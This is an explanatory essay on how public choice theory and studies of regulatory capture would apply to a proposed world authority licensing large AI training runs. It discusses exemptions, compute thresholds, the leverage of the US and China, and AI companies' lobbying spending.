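# Regulatory capture and public choice theory applied to a world enforcement authority

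## What would a world enforcement authority decide, and what would capturing it mean?

A world enforcement authority is a single body with worldwide power to enforce a small set of rules. None exists. Some researchers want one for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect limits on dangerous systems to fail unless the limits bind every country at once. Its decisions would be worth a great deal to companies and governments, and scholars have worried for more than half a century that regulators in that position may be captured. Regulatory capture occurs when a particular group, through its own efforts, steadily turns a regulator's decisions away from the public interest and towards its own. Much of the reasoning about capture comes from public choice theory, the study of politics that assumes voters, officials and lobbies pursue their own aims, as people do in markets.

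No world enforcement authority exists, so every claim about how somebody would capture one is an inference from theory or from the record of a comparable body.

### Why anyone wants a single authority

The most general form of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would count. Bostrom was interested in the ability of all singletons to solve global coordination problems. The first he lists is the arms race, which everyone may want to end but nobody wants to quit alone.

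People who want a halt to AI development think it fits that description. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused with no enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but the argument depends only on somebody catching up.

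This job requires far less than a full singleton. Bostrom allowed for a limited kind, a superintelligent machine that acts only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", and he warned against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of a large bureaucracy. Narrow-mandate proposals for AI also limit the enforcer's role, but they give the work to people in an organisation with a budget and a staff, which could have those vices.

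A common model for a world enforcement authority is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). As *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes it, the IAEA inspects nuclear sites and reports to a board of 35 member states, which can send a case to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot punish anyone. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches an International AI Agency along these lines. It would monitor national regulators, who might in time have to approve the largest training runs in advance, and states without a certified regime would lose access to imported advanced chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further. It bans training runs above a set size, requires approval for runs in a band below that, and initially puts a council of the United States and China in charge.

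*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports sceptics' reply that governments have no shared view of AI's dangers to match their reaction to Hiroshima. Belfield's best point on the other side is that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59. That would help with policing but would not make governments agree.

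### Where matters stand in late 2026

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models among the proposed contents, but no licences or penalties. For now, he asked states to "begin discussions". He leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will be in office when the deadline arrives. One candidate for the post has gone further, as the headline of AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) shows.

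The UN has two new bodies for AI, but neither can forbid anything. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres described them to the Security Council the day after the summit as a Global Dialogue that gives every country a voice and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence. If anything, Washington is moving away from binding rules. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that President Trump gathered leading AI executives in September to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

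By contrast, there are many designs. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review, counted 49 proposals for new bodies and sorted them into seven models, one of which is the enforcement of standards or restrictions. More have followed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises one, a 2025 plan for a UN-convened agency by 2028, and warns that any such institution must account for capture by industry. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

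### An illustrative authority

Discussions of capture quickly become vague unless they refer to particular decisions, so it helps to use one hypothetical design throughout. States sign a founding treaty and appoint a board, the board appoints a director, and the director hires examiners and inspectors. The authority licenses AI training runs above a set size, inspects data centres, grants exemptions and punishes breaches.

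Proposals usually measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them give figures, and their outright bans start at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The illustrative authority uses the looser figures, which two of the four share. A developer needs a licence for a run of 10^25 operations or more, and runs above 10^27 are banned unless the authority grants an exemption. For scale, Belfield puts the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations.

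This authority also enforces its own rulings by imposing fines, closing data centres or cutting off chip supplies, which makes it stronger than both the IAEA and Belfield's agency. This section assumes a stronger body because one that can only write reports offers less to anyone who might want to capture it.

Several of its decisions would be worth money or power to somebody:

- **The thresholds.** The lowest and highest of the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. A company whose next model falls in between has a product or has nothing, depending on the figure.
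- **Licences, and their timing.** A refusal can end a project. A delay of some months, in an industry this fast, may do nearly as much for the applicant's rivals.
- **Exemptions.** If the ban holds for everyone else, the one company with an exemption has no competitor above the line. What it earns as a result is a rent: income above what competition would allow, created here by a rule.
- **Which chips count.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes first to exclude hardware that could not support a large run, then to check the rest. Scher and colleagues draw their line at the equivalent of 16 H100s, a high-end Nvidia chip, or roughly $500,000 of hardware in 2025. Owners just below such a line never meet an inspector.
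- **What inspectors learn.** Checking compliance means identifying the models, data and code that ran on the chips, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains, and these are exactly what a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would like to steal.
- **Penalties and posts.** Somebody decides whether a breach costs a fine or a data centre, and somebody decides who becomes director.

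Profit is not the only motive. A government might care more about having a rival country's licence refused than about having its own companies' licences granted.

### What counts as capture

Economists describe delegation as a relation between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out with aims and knowledge of its own. The authority would involve a long chain of these relations, in which citizens delegate to governments, governments to a board, the board to a director, and the director to an examiner reading a safety file that few people in the world can understand. Public choice theory predicts trouble at each link, because each agent has career interests and opinions of its own and the principal sees only part of what the agent does. The economist George Stigler gave the most famous answer to the question of who is best placed to exploit this, arguing that industries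 acquire regulation for their own benefit.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes two definitions of capture from a 2006 review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó. In the broad sense, capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should control them. Neither definition suits a world authority very well. The broad one includes all successful lobbying, even lobbying that improved the decision. The narrow one excludes capture by governments, or by an industry with five or ten serious companies instead of one.

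The Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014) define capture more strictly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. The regulated industry must push regulation away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", and must do so by its own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture must therefore give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, and show that policy shifted away from it. They must also show that the industry made deliberate efforts effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. An industry's gain from a rule is weak evidence of capture, since drift or error could have the same result. Carpenter and Moss say "industry" for convenience and accept that other interests, such as labour unions, can capture a regulator too. The wider definition is essential for a world authority, because states might capture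 it too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, likewise argues that many interests besides the regulated firms could try to sway one.

The hard part of defining capture is defining the public interest. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking it from the statute, so that capture happens when special interests bend policy away from what the legislature intended. For a world enforcement authority, the equivalent of the statute would be the founding treaty. This standard is workable, but it can't be used to identify special interests' influence over the drafting of the treaty itself.

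Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. A weakly captured regulator does less good than it should but still leaves the public better off than no regulation would. When capture is strong, abolishing or entirely replacing the regulator would benefit the public. If unlimited AI training is as dangerous as the authority's supporters believe, even a badly biased authority could be better than none, and people who saw the bias clearly might rightly keep it. But that justification holds only while the authority keeps stopping dangerous training runs, and it fails once the captors can get those runs approved.

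### One licence, granted for different reasons

Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, applies for a licence to train a model using 10^26 operations. Under the treaty, examiners must refuse unless the developer's safety case covers the risk that the model could mount cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe, and operators of nuclear power plants have to supply them. The first version of the application doesn't cover cyberattacks, but the authority eventually grants the licence.

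Perhaps the developer paid the examiner. That is bribery, a hidden exchange for a particular decision, and if the director finds out and dismisses the examiner, the next incomplete file may well fail. Bribery can be a tool of capture if it becomes routine, but it is risky. De Chiara and Schwarz model how firms sway regulators through both hidden payments and the revolving door, in which officials take jobs at the companies they oversaw. An examiner who hopes for such a job may be lenient even if no one has offered one.

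Or the developer, told of the gap, ran new tests, published the results and argued its case in front of critics, and the examiners changed their minds. This is ordinary lobbying, and granting the licence may be the right decision. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* distinguishes industry effort that only shifts an official's preferences from effort that also produces useful information. The two are hard to separate in practice, because in Tai's model the prospect of winning over the official can lead the industry to produce more information.

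In a third version, the examiners recommended refusal, but the board overruled them by a recorded vote under its treaty powers because the largest member states wanted the model built. This may be reckless, but it is open control, because the examiners work for the board. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues explicitly gives control to Washington and Beijing. Open control is harder to distinguish from capture in two cases. In the first, a government that could not win the vote privately pressures its own nationals on the staff, which is an attempt at capture by a member. In the second, the developer has already won over the governments, so it has captured them rather than the authority's staff.

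Capture of the authority itself would be less dramatic than any of these, and nobody would need to be paid. Over several years, the large developers would lend the authority their engineers, write the tests it uses and persuade its staff that a missing section on cyberattacks is a formality for an experienced applicant. The authority would then approve this file, as it had approved a dozen before it, but refuse a newcomer with the same gap. No single licence could establish capture. An outsider would need a series of decisions, the treaty's standard to compare them with, and some evidence that the developers intended the change.

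### What a national regulator has and this one lacks

If a national regulator behaved this way, voters could punish the government that appointed it. The world authority would answer only to governments, which have unequal influence. At the Barbados summit, the host's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained that small states often get no say in the rules that affect them. A citizen angry about a licence would have to persuade a national government, which would then have to persuade a board on which it might not have a seat.

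Rival jurisdictions also help correct bad government. Bostrom writes that when a single state goes wrong, others overtake it, some of its people leave, ideas filter in from abroad, and more successful societies serve as a model for reform. None of this works against a bad singleton, since nothing lies outside it. An authority limited to AI training is a much milder case, because states and their rivalries would survive in every other field. Within its field, though, a developer whom the authority treated unfairly could not move to another country and train there, and nobody could compare the authority's licensing record with that of a second regulator working under different rules.

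Finally, a national regulator answers to courts, which can quash its decisions and order it to release documents, and to police, who can arrest its officials. In the illustrative design, no court or police force stands above the authority, and national police could act against its staff only as far as the treaty allowed. The IAEA, by contrast, hands its hardest cases to a different body. Member states could still discipline the authority by cutting its budget or rewriting the treaty, but they would have to agree, and the governments that benefit from the bias would have little reason to.

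## Why do small groups with much at stake beat large ones?

The governments and companies that gain from a biased authority have an obvious reason to defend it. It is harder to explain why everyone else, who might outnumber them by billions, would let them. The usual explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, and much of the theory of capture relies on it.

### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued against the common belief that groups act on their shared interests much as individuals act on their own. His later summary, *Collective action* (2008), uses the example of farmers who grow the same crop and would all gain from an import tariff. If the tariff passes, every grower gets the higher price, including those who paid no dues to the organisation that lobbied for it. One farmer's dues will almost certainly not determine whether it passes. Each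 farmer therefore does best by keeping the money and hoping the others pay, which economists call free riding. If they all reason this way, nobody lobbies, even though each would gladly have paid if that had secured the tariff.

The problem gets worse as the group grows. If an industry has two identical firms, each receives half the benefit of any lobbying it does, which may be enough to make lobbying alone worthwhile. Each also notices what the other does, so they can bargain. With ten firms, each firm's share falls to a tenth, and with a million members, it falls to a millionth. In a group that large, nobody notices when one member drops out, so there is nothing to bargain about. Olson concluded that in such groups "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". Ostrom, a political scientist who spent much of her career studying the exceptions,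 notes that this became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

Some very large groups do organise. Olson explained this by their selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that individual members receive depending on whether they contributed. Trade unions make membership a condition of employment. Medical associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. American farm organisations deduct their dues from the rebates that farmers receive from cooperatives, and the insurers State Farm and Nationwide, according to Econlib, began by selling policies to farmers in affiliation with the Farm Bureau. But consumers and taxpayers have mostly found no such incentives, and neither have firms trying to enter an industry that a cartel controls. Those firms would include any start-up that a world authority had refused a licence.

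### An exemption worth 10 billion dollars

Suppose the authority is considering an exemption that would let one developer train a model above the ban's limit. The exemption is worth $10 billion to the developer but costs each of the world's 8 billion people $5, perhaps through higher prices and a slightly greater risk of an accident. The public loses $40 billion, four times what the developer gains, so anyone who added up the gains and losses would refuse.

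The developer should be willing to spend $10 million on lobbying if this raises its chance of success by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The same change in the odds is worth half a cent to a single citizen. Even a citizen who was certain to stop the exemption by spending money would not gain by spending more than $5, and finding out that the exemption exists would probably take time worth more than that. Economists call the decision not to find out rational ignorance.

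The public could easily afford to fight the exemption, since $1.25 from each person would match the developer's entire gain. But a selfish person would contribute $1.25 only if it cut the chance of the exemption by at least 25 percentage points, and no payment that small could do that.

Ignorance and free riding are separate obstacles. If the exemption cost each person $5,000 instead of $5, many people would find it worth reading about. But a $50 contribution would still have to raise the chance of defeating it by one percentage point to pay for itself. So purely self-interested people might do very little about an exemption even if they believed it put their own lives at risk.

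The example makes the public look more helpless than it would be. Losses are never spread this evenly, and a rival developer that stood to lose $2 billion would fight hard. Some people would give far more than $5 because they care about others. A lawsuit costs the same whether it protects a thousand people or 8 billion, so a few committed donors might be enough to fund one. Most importantly, governments can tax, which is how societies normally overcome free riding. At $5 each, the citizens of a country of 1.4 billion lose $7 billion in total, not far short of the developer's gain. Their government has a motive to oppose the exemption if it takes that loss seriously, though it may not if the citizens haven't noticed. A country of one million loses only $5 million and would probably leave the fight to larger countries. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small" and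 said it occurs in military alliances and international organisations.

### Stigler's market for regulation

Olson's theory is about who organises, and George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) takes up what organised groups then buy, and from whom. Stigler treated regulation as a product. Only the state has the power to coerce. Industries want to use that power, and politicians sell them its use. He thought that industries acquired their regulation this way "as a rule".

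On the demand side, he listed four things that an industry might want from the state:

- a direct subsidy, like the $1.5 billion that US domestic airlines had received by 1968 for "air mail", even if they carried no mail
- control over the entry of new rivals, as when the Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, went more than three decades without allowing a single new trunk airline
- power over substitutes and complements, since butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread
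- price-fixing, which stops the firms already inside from undercutting one another.

An industry may prefer import quotas to a cash subsidy, even when the subsidy would cost the public less. Stigler put the cost of US oil import quotas at $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, and thought half as much in cash would have suited the industry equally well. He argued that the industry preferred quotas because refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to refining.

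An exemption from a worldwide AI ban is a very pure form of control over entry, and a developer that had one would want the ban kept and strictly enforced. It would also have a commercial reason to oppose substitutes. If a rival learned to get similar capabilities from smaller training runs, the exempt developer could argue, entirely in terms of safety, that the authority should lower its threshold. Price-fixing has no obvious counterpart under such a ban.

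On the supply side, politicians need votes and resources. Voters choose rarely, and only between whole packages of policies. A representative who turns away ten large industries will face ten well-funded efforts to elect somebody more accommodating. That representative cannot stay in office on the support of people who dislike oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary naval shipyards, because few of them know or care enough to vote on those issues. So the industry provides campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers, and in return gets much of what it wants.

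An industry that wins favorable regulation doesn't get everything it wants. A firm's political strength differs from its market share, so the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. Outsiders also influence regulation, which is why small American towns had more television channels than the broadcasters' revenues justified.

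### How good was his evidence?

Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state regulation. In the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where the average rail journey was long, because trucks competed poorly with trains over long distances. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks in 48 states. For six-wheel trucks they accounted for about a quarter, and the effect of road quality was not statistically significant, although he described all three factors as significant. His most striking evidence came from Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

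The statistical result can also be explained without regulatory capture. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, cite Daniel Carpenter's point that thinly populated states may have both longer rail journeys and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. Legislators who cared only about safety might therefore have set the same weight limits.

The second test covered 11 licensed occupations, from barbers to embalmers. Stigler expected states to license an occupation earlier where it was larger, and so had more votes, and where more of its members lived in big cities, where they could organise more easily. Nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all in the expected direction. Some of the other 13 were in the opposite direction. He called the results "not robust" and partly blamed crude data. A comparison of licensed and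 unlicensed professions added what he called "a modicum" of support. Here too, states may instead have licensed occupations where customers most needed protection.

This is weak evidence for a claim about what happens "as a rule". The theory also fits later health, safety and environmental rules less well, as Sam Peltzman acknowledges in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). An AI ban would belong with these later rules.

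In his licensing study, Stigler noticed that occupations with a national labour market, such as engineers and college teachers, were unlicensed or only partly licensed. A single state could not protect them, because employers would recruit elsewhere. The same limit applies to any national AI regulator that favours domestic developers, since customers can buy from abroad. A worldwide authority would remove that limit. If Stigler was right about why protection fails when it covers only part of a market, protection from a world authority should be worth more to companies than anything a national regulator can offer, and they should be willing to pay more to get it.

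### Peltzman's correction

Stigler's model resembles an auction in which one group wins the right to tax everyone else. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, wrote the model down formally and found that the winner should get less than the auction suggests. He began with a regulator who wants the largest possible majority, M:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of potential voters and n is the number who gain from the regulator's decision. Each gainer supports the regulator with probability f, and each loser opposes the regulator with probability h. Both probabilities depend on how much the person gains or loses and on how much the gainers spend to calm the opposition.

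For an industry whose prices the regulator sets, he replaced this with a support function, M(p, π). Support falls as the price p rises, because consumers object, and rises with the producers' profit π. Profit itself depends on the price. The regulator does best at the price where

−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (∂π/∂p)

The left side is the support that a slightly higher price loses among consumers, and the right side is the support it gains among producers through their extra profit. If consumers object at all, the left side is positive, so the right side must be too, which means that profit would still rise if the price went up a little. The regulator has therefore set a price below the one a cartel would choose. At the cartel's price, a small cut costs producers almost nothing but still pleases consumers, so a regulator who needs support from both will always make it.

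Peltzman drew several predictions from this, mostly without testing them. He expected regulation to lean towards producers in a slump and towards consumers in a boom, because the regulator spreads both losses and gains. When costs rise, consumers would bear part of the increase. Politicians would prefer to regulate monopolies or highly competitive industries, because prices there are furthest from the political optimum. Some members of the losing group would receive favours, such as subsidised prices, if small favours were enough to quiet them.

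Peltzman also saw how the balance can shift against small groups. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, he recalls working in 1970–71 on a White House plan for more competition in freight. Truckers and the Teamsters union lobbied hard against it, while the shippers who would have gained did little. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the planners that most of the 435 districts had some truckers and a Teamsters local, and the plan went no further. A few years later, Ford revived it as president. By then inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and Congress was paying billions to cover the losses of a bankrupt railway. The whole agenda soon became law. Peltzman explains Ford's reversal by saying that times had changed and the old arrangement had become too costly to keep.

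### What changes when nobody votes

The natural way to adapt Peltzman's function to an AI authority is to replace the price with the number of exemptions. Each exemption raises developers' profits and the public's risk, and the authority stops granting them when one more would lose as much support as it gained. How soon it stops depends on whose support it needs. Peltzman assumed "sufficient competition for the regulator's office", with voters influencing the outcome at least indirectly, but no voter would choose the authority's director.

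Peltzman allowed for appointed regulators, reasoning that voters judge politicians partly by the people they appoint. With a world authority, that link would be very indirect, and some of the governments on the board would not face competitive elections at all. Public opposition would still count in his model, but for less, so the model predicts more exemptions.

A world authority may also face little competition in supplying political favours. Stigler thought that rival parties keep down the price of these favours, and that a party with no serious rival would charge more. A single authority has no rival, and although candidates might compete to be its director, they would be competing for the support of governments.

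In the theory, however, industries also gain influence by delivering votes in elections, and a frontier developer would be less able to do this than truckers were. Truckers were powerful because they lived in nearly every district. A frontier developer employs few people, in few countries, and could deliver hardly any votes on the board by itself. It would have to work through its home government or offer something other than votes.

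Rational ignorance should be worse under a world authority, which is about as far from local as government can get. Stigler observed that people have more reason to learn about their local schools than about a whole state's school system. The authority's narrow mandate would help somewhat, because journalists and campaigners would have only a few kinds of decision to watch, but in national politics it would still be one issue among hundreds. Gary Becker later modelled a contest among many pressure groups, but people not yet born cannot form a group to take part.

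The theory's assumption that regulation only moves wealth from one group to another may be the one that fits worst here. An AI catastrophe could kill the developer's shareholders and the authority's inspectors along with everyone else, which gives them a reason for restraint that trucking companies never had. That reason is weakened because the developer would keep all the profit from an exemption while bearing only a small part of the risk, and its managers may sincerely believe that their own model is safe. Stigler's account is also commonly criticized for assuming narrow, self-interested motives, as Carrigan and Coglianese mention. The authority's officials might believe in their mission, since a new body set up to prevent disaster would probably attract people who wanted to prevent one.

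These changes suggest that an unelected authority would still have to balance interests, but mainly those of governments and large companies. This is an inference from models of American price regulation, so it deserves only moderate confidence.

### Who captures whom?

The economist Randall Holcombe, in *Rethinking Regulatory Capture*, accepts most of Stigler's account but reverses its conclusion, arguing that the protected firm ends up as the captive. The firm comes to depend on its protection, and whoever can withdraw it can demand support for leaving it in place. McChesney (1987), in *Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation*, had already pointed out that groups organise to avoid losses from government action as well as to obtain gains.

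Holcombe's first example is the US airlines, which regulation shielded from competition until 1978. He calls Eastern, Braniff, Pan American and TWA victims of deregulation. They are only moderately good evidence, because some of them survived more than a decade afterwards, and a bankruptcy doesn't show that an airline had been paying anyone off. His better example is Disney, which Florida had let run its own local government around Walt Disney World since 1967. In 2022 the company opposed a law that the governor and legislature supported, and the legislature repealed the privilege.

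An exempt AI developer would be more exposed than Disney. It might have spent billions of dollars on a training run that is legal only because of the exemption, and if it lost the exemption it could not move the work to another country. Officials, or a government with influence over them, could ask for a great deal in return for leaving the exemption in place, including favours that had nothing to do with AI safety. Vague rules would make this easier. The Mercatus Center's *Randall G. Holcombe*, an essay on his book *Political Capitalism*, explains his view that vague wording gives officials cover to demand something in return for not acting, and that only elites who can bargain easily are able to make such deals. A treaty that required an "adequate" safety case and let the authority decide what was adequate would encourage deals of this kind.

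Removing the power to revoke exemptions would protect developers from this kind of pressure, but the authority could not then stop a developer whose model turned out to be dangerous.

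## Which states, firms and factions would have the strongest motives and the best access?

Olson and Stigler explain why a small group with a lot at stake tends to win, but several such groups would compete for influence over a world enforcement authority. Four tests help to compare them: how much the group would gain or lose from the authority's decisions, how easily its members could act together, whether it could reach the people who decide, and whether the authority could do its job without the group. The last test deserves the most weight, because a group the authority needs has leverage even when everyone else objects.

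Any ranking is partly guesswork. The ratings for the United States and China draw on a theory of how powerful states sway international bodies, which the political scientist Randall Stone (2013) summarised in *Informal governance in international organizations*. Lobbying records and interviews support some of the ratings for companies, and all the other ratings are judgements.

| Rank | Candidate | Stake | Ease of organising | Access | Authority's dependence | Basis |
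|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | Very high | High | Very high | Very high | Stone's theory; judgement for AI |
| 2 | China | Very high | High | High | Very high | Stone's theory; judgement for AI |
| 3 | Frontier developers | Very high | High | Medium | High | Lobbying records and interviews; judgement on dependence |
| 4 | States that host chip plants | High | High | Medium | High | Judgement |
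| 5 | Chipmakers | High | High | Medium | High | Lobbying records for access; otherwise judgement |
| 6 | Security services | High | High | Medium, mostly hidden | Medium | Judgement |
| 7 | Verification contractors | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Interviews about AI auditors; otherwise judgement |
| 8 | The authority's host country | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Judgement |
| 9 | States that host only data centres | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Judgement |

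The order from third to sixth is close, and a different treaty could change it.

### The two states that could walk away

Stone starts from the premise that international organisations often depart from their written rules. Some never hold a vote, for example, so you can learn little about who gets their way by counting votes. He distinguishes formal power, such as votes and vetoes, from structural and informal power. A state has structural power if it has an attractive alternative to the organisation and would harm the other members by using it. It has informal power if it can get what it wants outside the normal channels, perhaps by lobbying the organisation's chief executive, although doing so has drawbacks.

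A state that could comfortably leave cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly hurt it. The weaker members want it to stay, so they reach a bargain with it, usually unspoken. The powerful state gets temporary control when its interests are strongly affected, and the weaker states get more formal power in ordinary times than their strength would otherwise earn them. Bad publicity normally does the powerful state enough harm to keep it from overriding the rules routinely. If that harm were too great, the powerful state might leave, and if it were too small, the weaker states might.

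Stone's main case in *Controlling Institutions* is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. He predicts that American influence will appear as exceptions to the fund's lending rules, and only for important countries that urgently need the money. He tests this against the IMF's own records of loan conditions and follows five crises, from Mexico in 1994–95 to Argentina in 2001. In his account, the fund's weak board and strong management preserve a back channel through which Washington can control it. Governments with little influence of their own ask the United States to intervene, and it extracts political concessions in return.

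The strongest members of an AI authority would have unusually good alternatives to membership. If the United States or China left and resumed large training runs, every remaining member would share the danger, and neither government would need to state the threat. Suppose Washington accepted losing votes on routine licences for years, but after reports of a secret training run abroad, asked the director to exempt an American military model from the ban. The director would know that refusing might lead the United States to leave.

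The authority would differ from the IMF in two ways. First, a loan eventually ends, but a trained model can be copied and kept, so a few weeks of control over the authority could have permanent effects. Second, the IMF had one leading state, while the authority would have two, the United States and China. Stone observes that where no single member dominates, a few major members share informal influence and negotiate over it. The two governments might block each other's exemptions, which would protect everyone else, or they might trade them. Trading seems more likely if both are eager to train larger models, and less likely if each mainly fears the other.

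The authority's design would affect how easy it is to influence informally. Stone argues that informal influence is easier where an executive has discretion than where judges have to justify their decisions in legal terms, as in disputes at the World Trade Organization. In the illustrative authority, the executive decides on exemptions, so Stone's theory predicts frequent private lobbying over them.

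Scholars disagree about how much of this is due to power. In the journal issue that Stone's article introduces, Kleine argues that European Union governments depart from their voting rules mainly to accommodate one another's domestic political needs. Some exceptions to an AI treaty might be sensible flexibility of that kind. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, a single override would not be capture, but an override in every crisis might be.

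### Smaller states and security services

States that host chip plants could have more influence than their size suggests. Many steps in the supply chain have only a few manufacturers, so an authority that punished violators by cutting off their chips would need those manufacturers' governments to enforce the order. But some of these governments depend on a larger ally for their defence, and the ally might end up using that leverage itself. A state with data centres but no chip plants would have much less influence. It might lose investment and tax revenue under a ban, but many other countries have data centres, so the authority could manage without any one of them.

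Security services have a strong motive because each would want to hide its own country's secrets from inspectors and learn what they find elsewhere. A service could try to recruit inspectors or get its own officers hired as inspectors, without persuading a board. The authority might also need intelligence agencies to tell it about hidden data centres. The main reason to rank security services below the states is that a service could often get what it wanted through its own government. But their aims may differ, and a foreign ministry might welcome inspections that its country's spies were quietly obstructing.

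The host country would control visas, policing and the authority's premises, so it could obstruct an unwelcome inspector. But it would have little reason to care about most licences unless it was also a leading AI state.

### What AI companies do in Washington

Frontier developers come third because they are few, have an enormous amount at stake and employ many of the people who understand the technology. Their lobbying of national governments, above all the American one, is the closest evidence of how they would treat the authority.

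OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the American watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. That was 22 percent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Anthropic's spending has risen especially steeply. It spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $2 million, and its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and White House officials, Axios reported in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*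 (2026).

These sums are still modest by the standards of the largest technology companies. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The three companies' quarterly total is less than a thousandth of the $10 billion exemption imagined earlier, so it may be a poor guide to what they would spend to win it.

The chipmaker Nvidia also spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times its 2024 total, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which notes that the White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that the lobbying caused the reversal. Under a world authority, a chipmaker would care most about which chips the rules cover, since it could design products to fall just below the threshold.

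A more basic weakness of lobbying totals as evidence of capture is that they don't show what the companies asked for. The head of one AI safety group told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO's article also notes that some companies favour more oversight. The totals also leave out election spending by AI groups. Developers aren't the only ones lobbying on AI, either. More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI in 2025, but software and services companies employed only 30 percent of them, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. The rest came from industries such as health care, finance and defence.

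Two academic studies have looked at companies' methods of influencing policy instead of their spending. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were in the United States, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in 9. The experts worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

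The interviews record what a small, non-random group of experts believed before much AI regulation existed. They can't show how often a method was used or whether it worked. Wei and colleagues also warn that capture of international institutions may take very different forms. Some of the answers are now out of date. One expert thought AI companies were not yet using regulation to keep out competitors because they hadn't managed to commercialise their products. By August 2026, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), a reprint of a Fortune newsletter.

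A larger study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events and "hyping technologies". The researchers found 249 instances of these patterns in 100 news articles. Arguments that regulation stifles innovation were common, as were reports of companies ignoring existing laws or stretching their meaning. The researchers also found ten cases of the revolving door, including four in which officials owned a stake in a company while in office.

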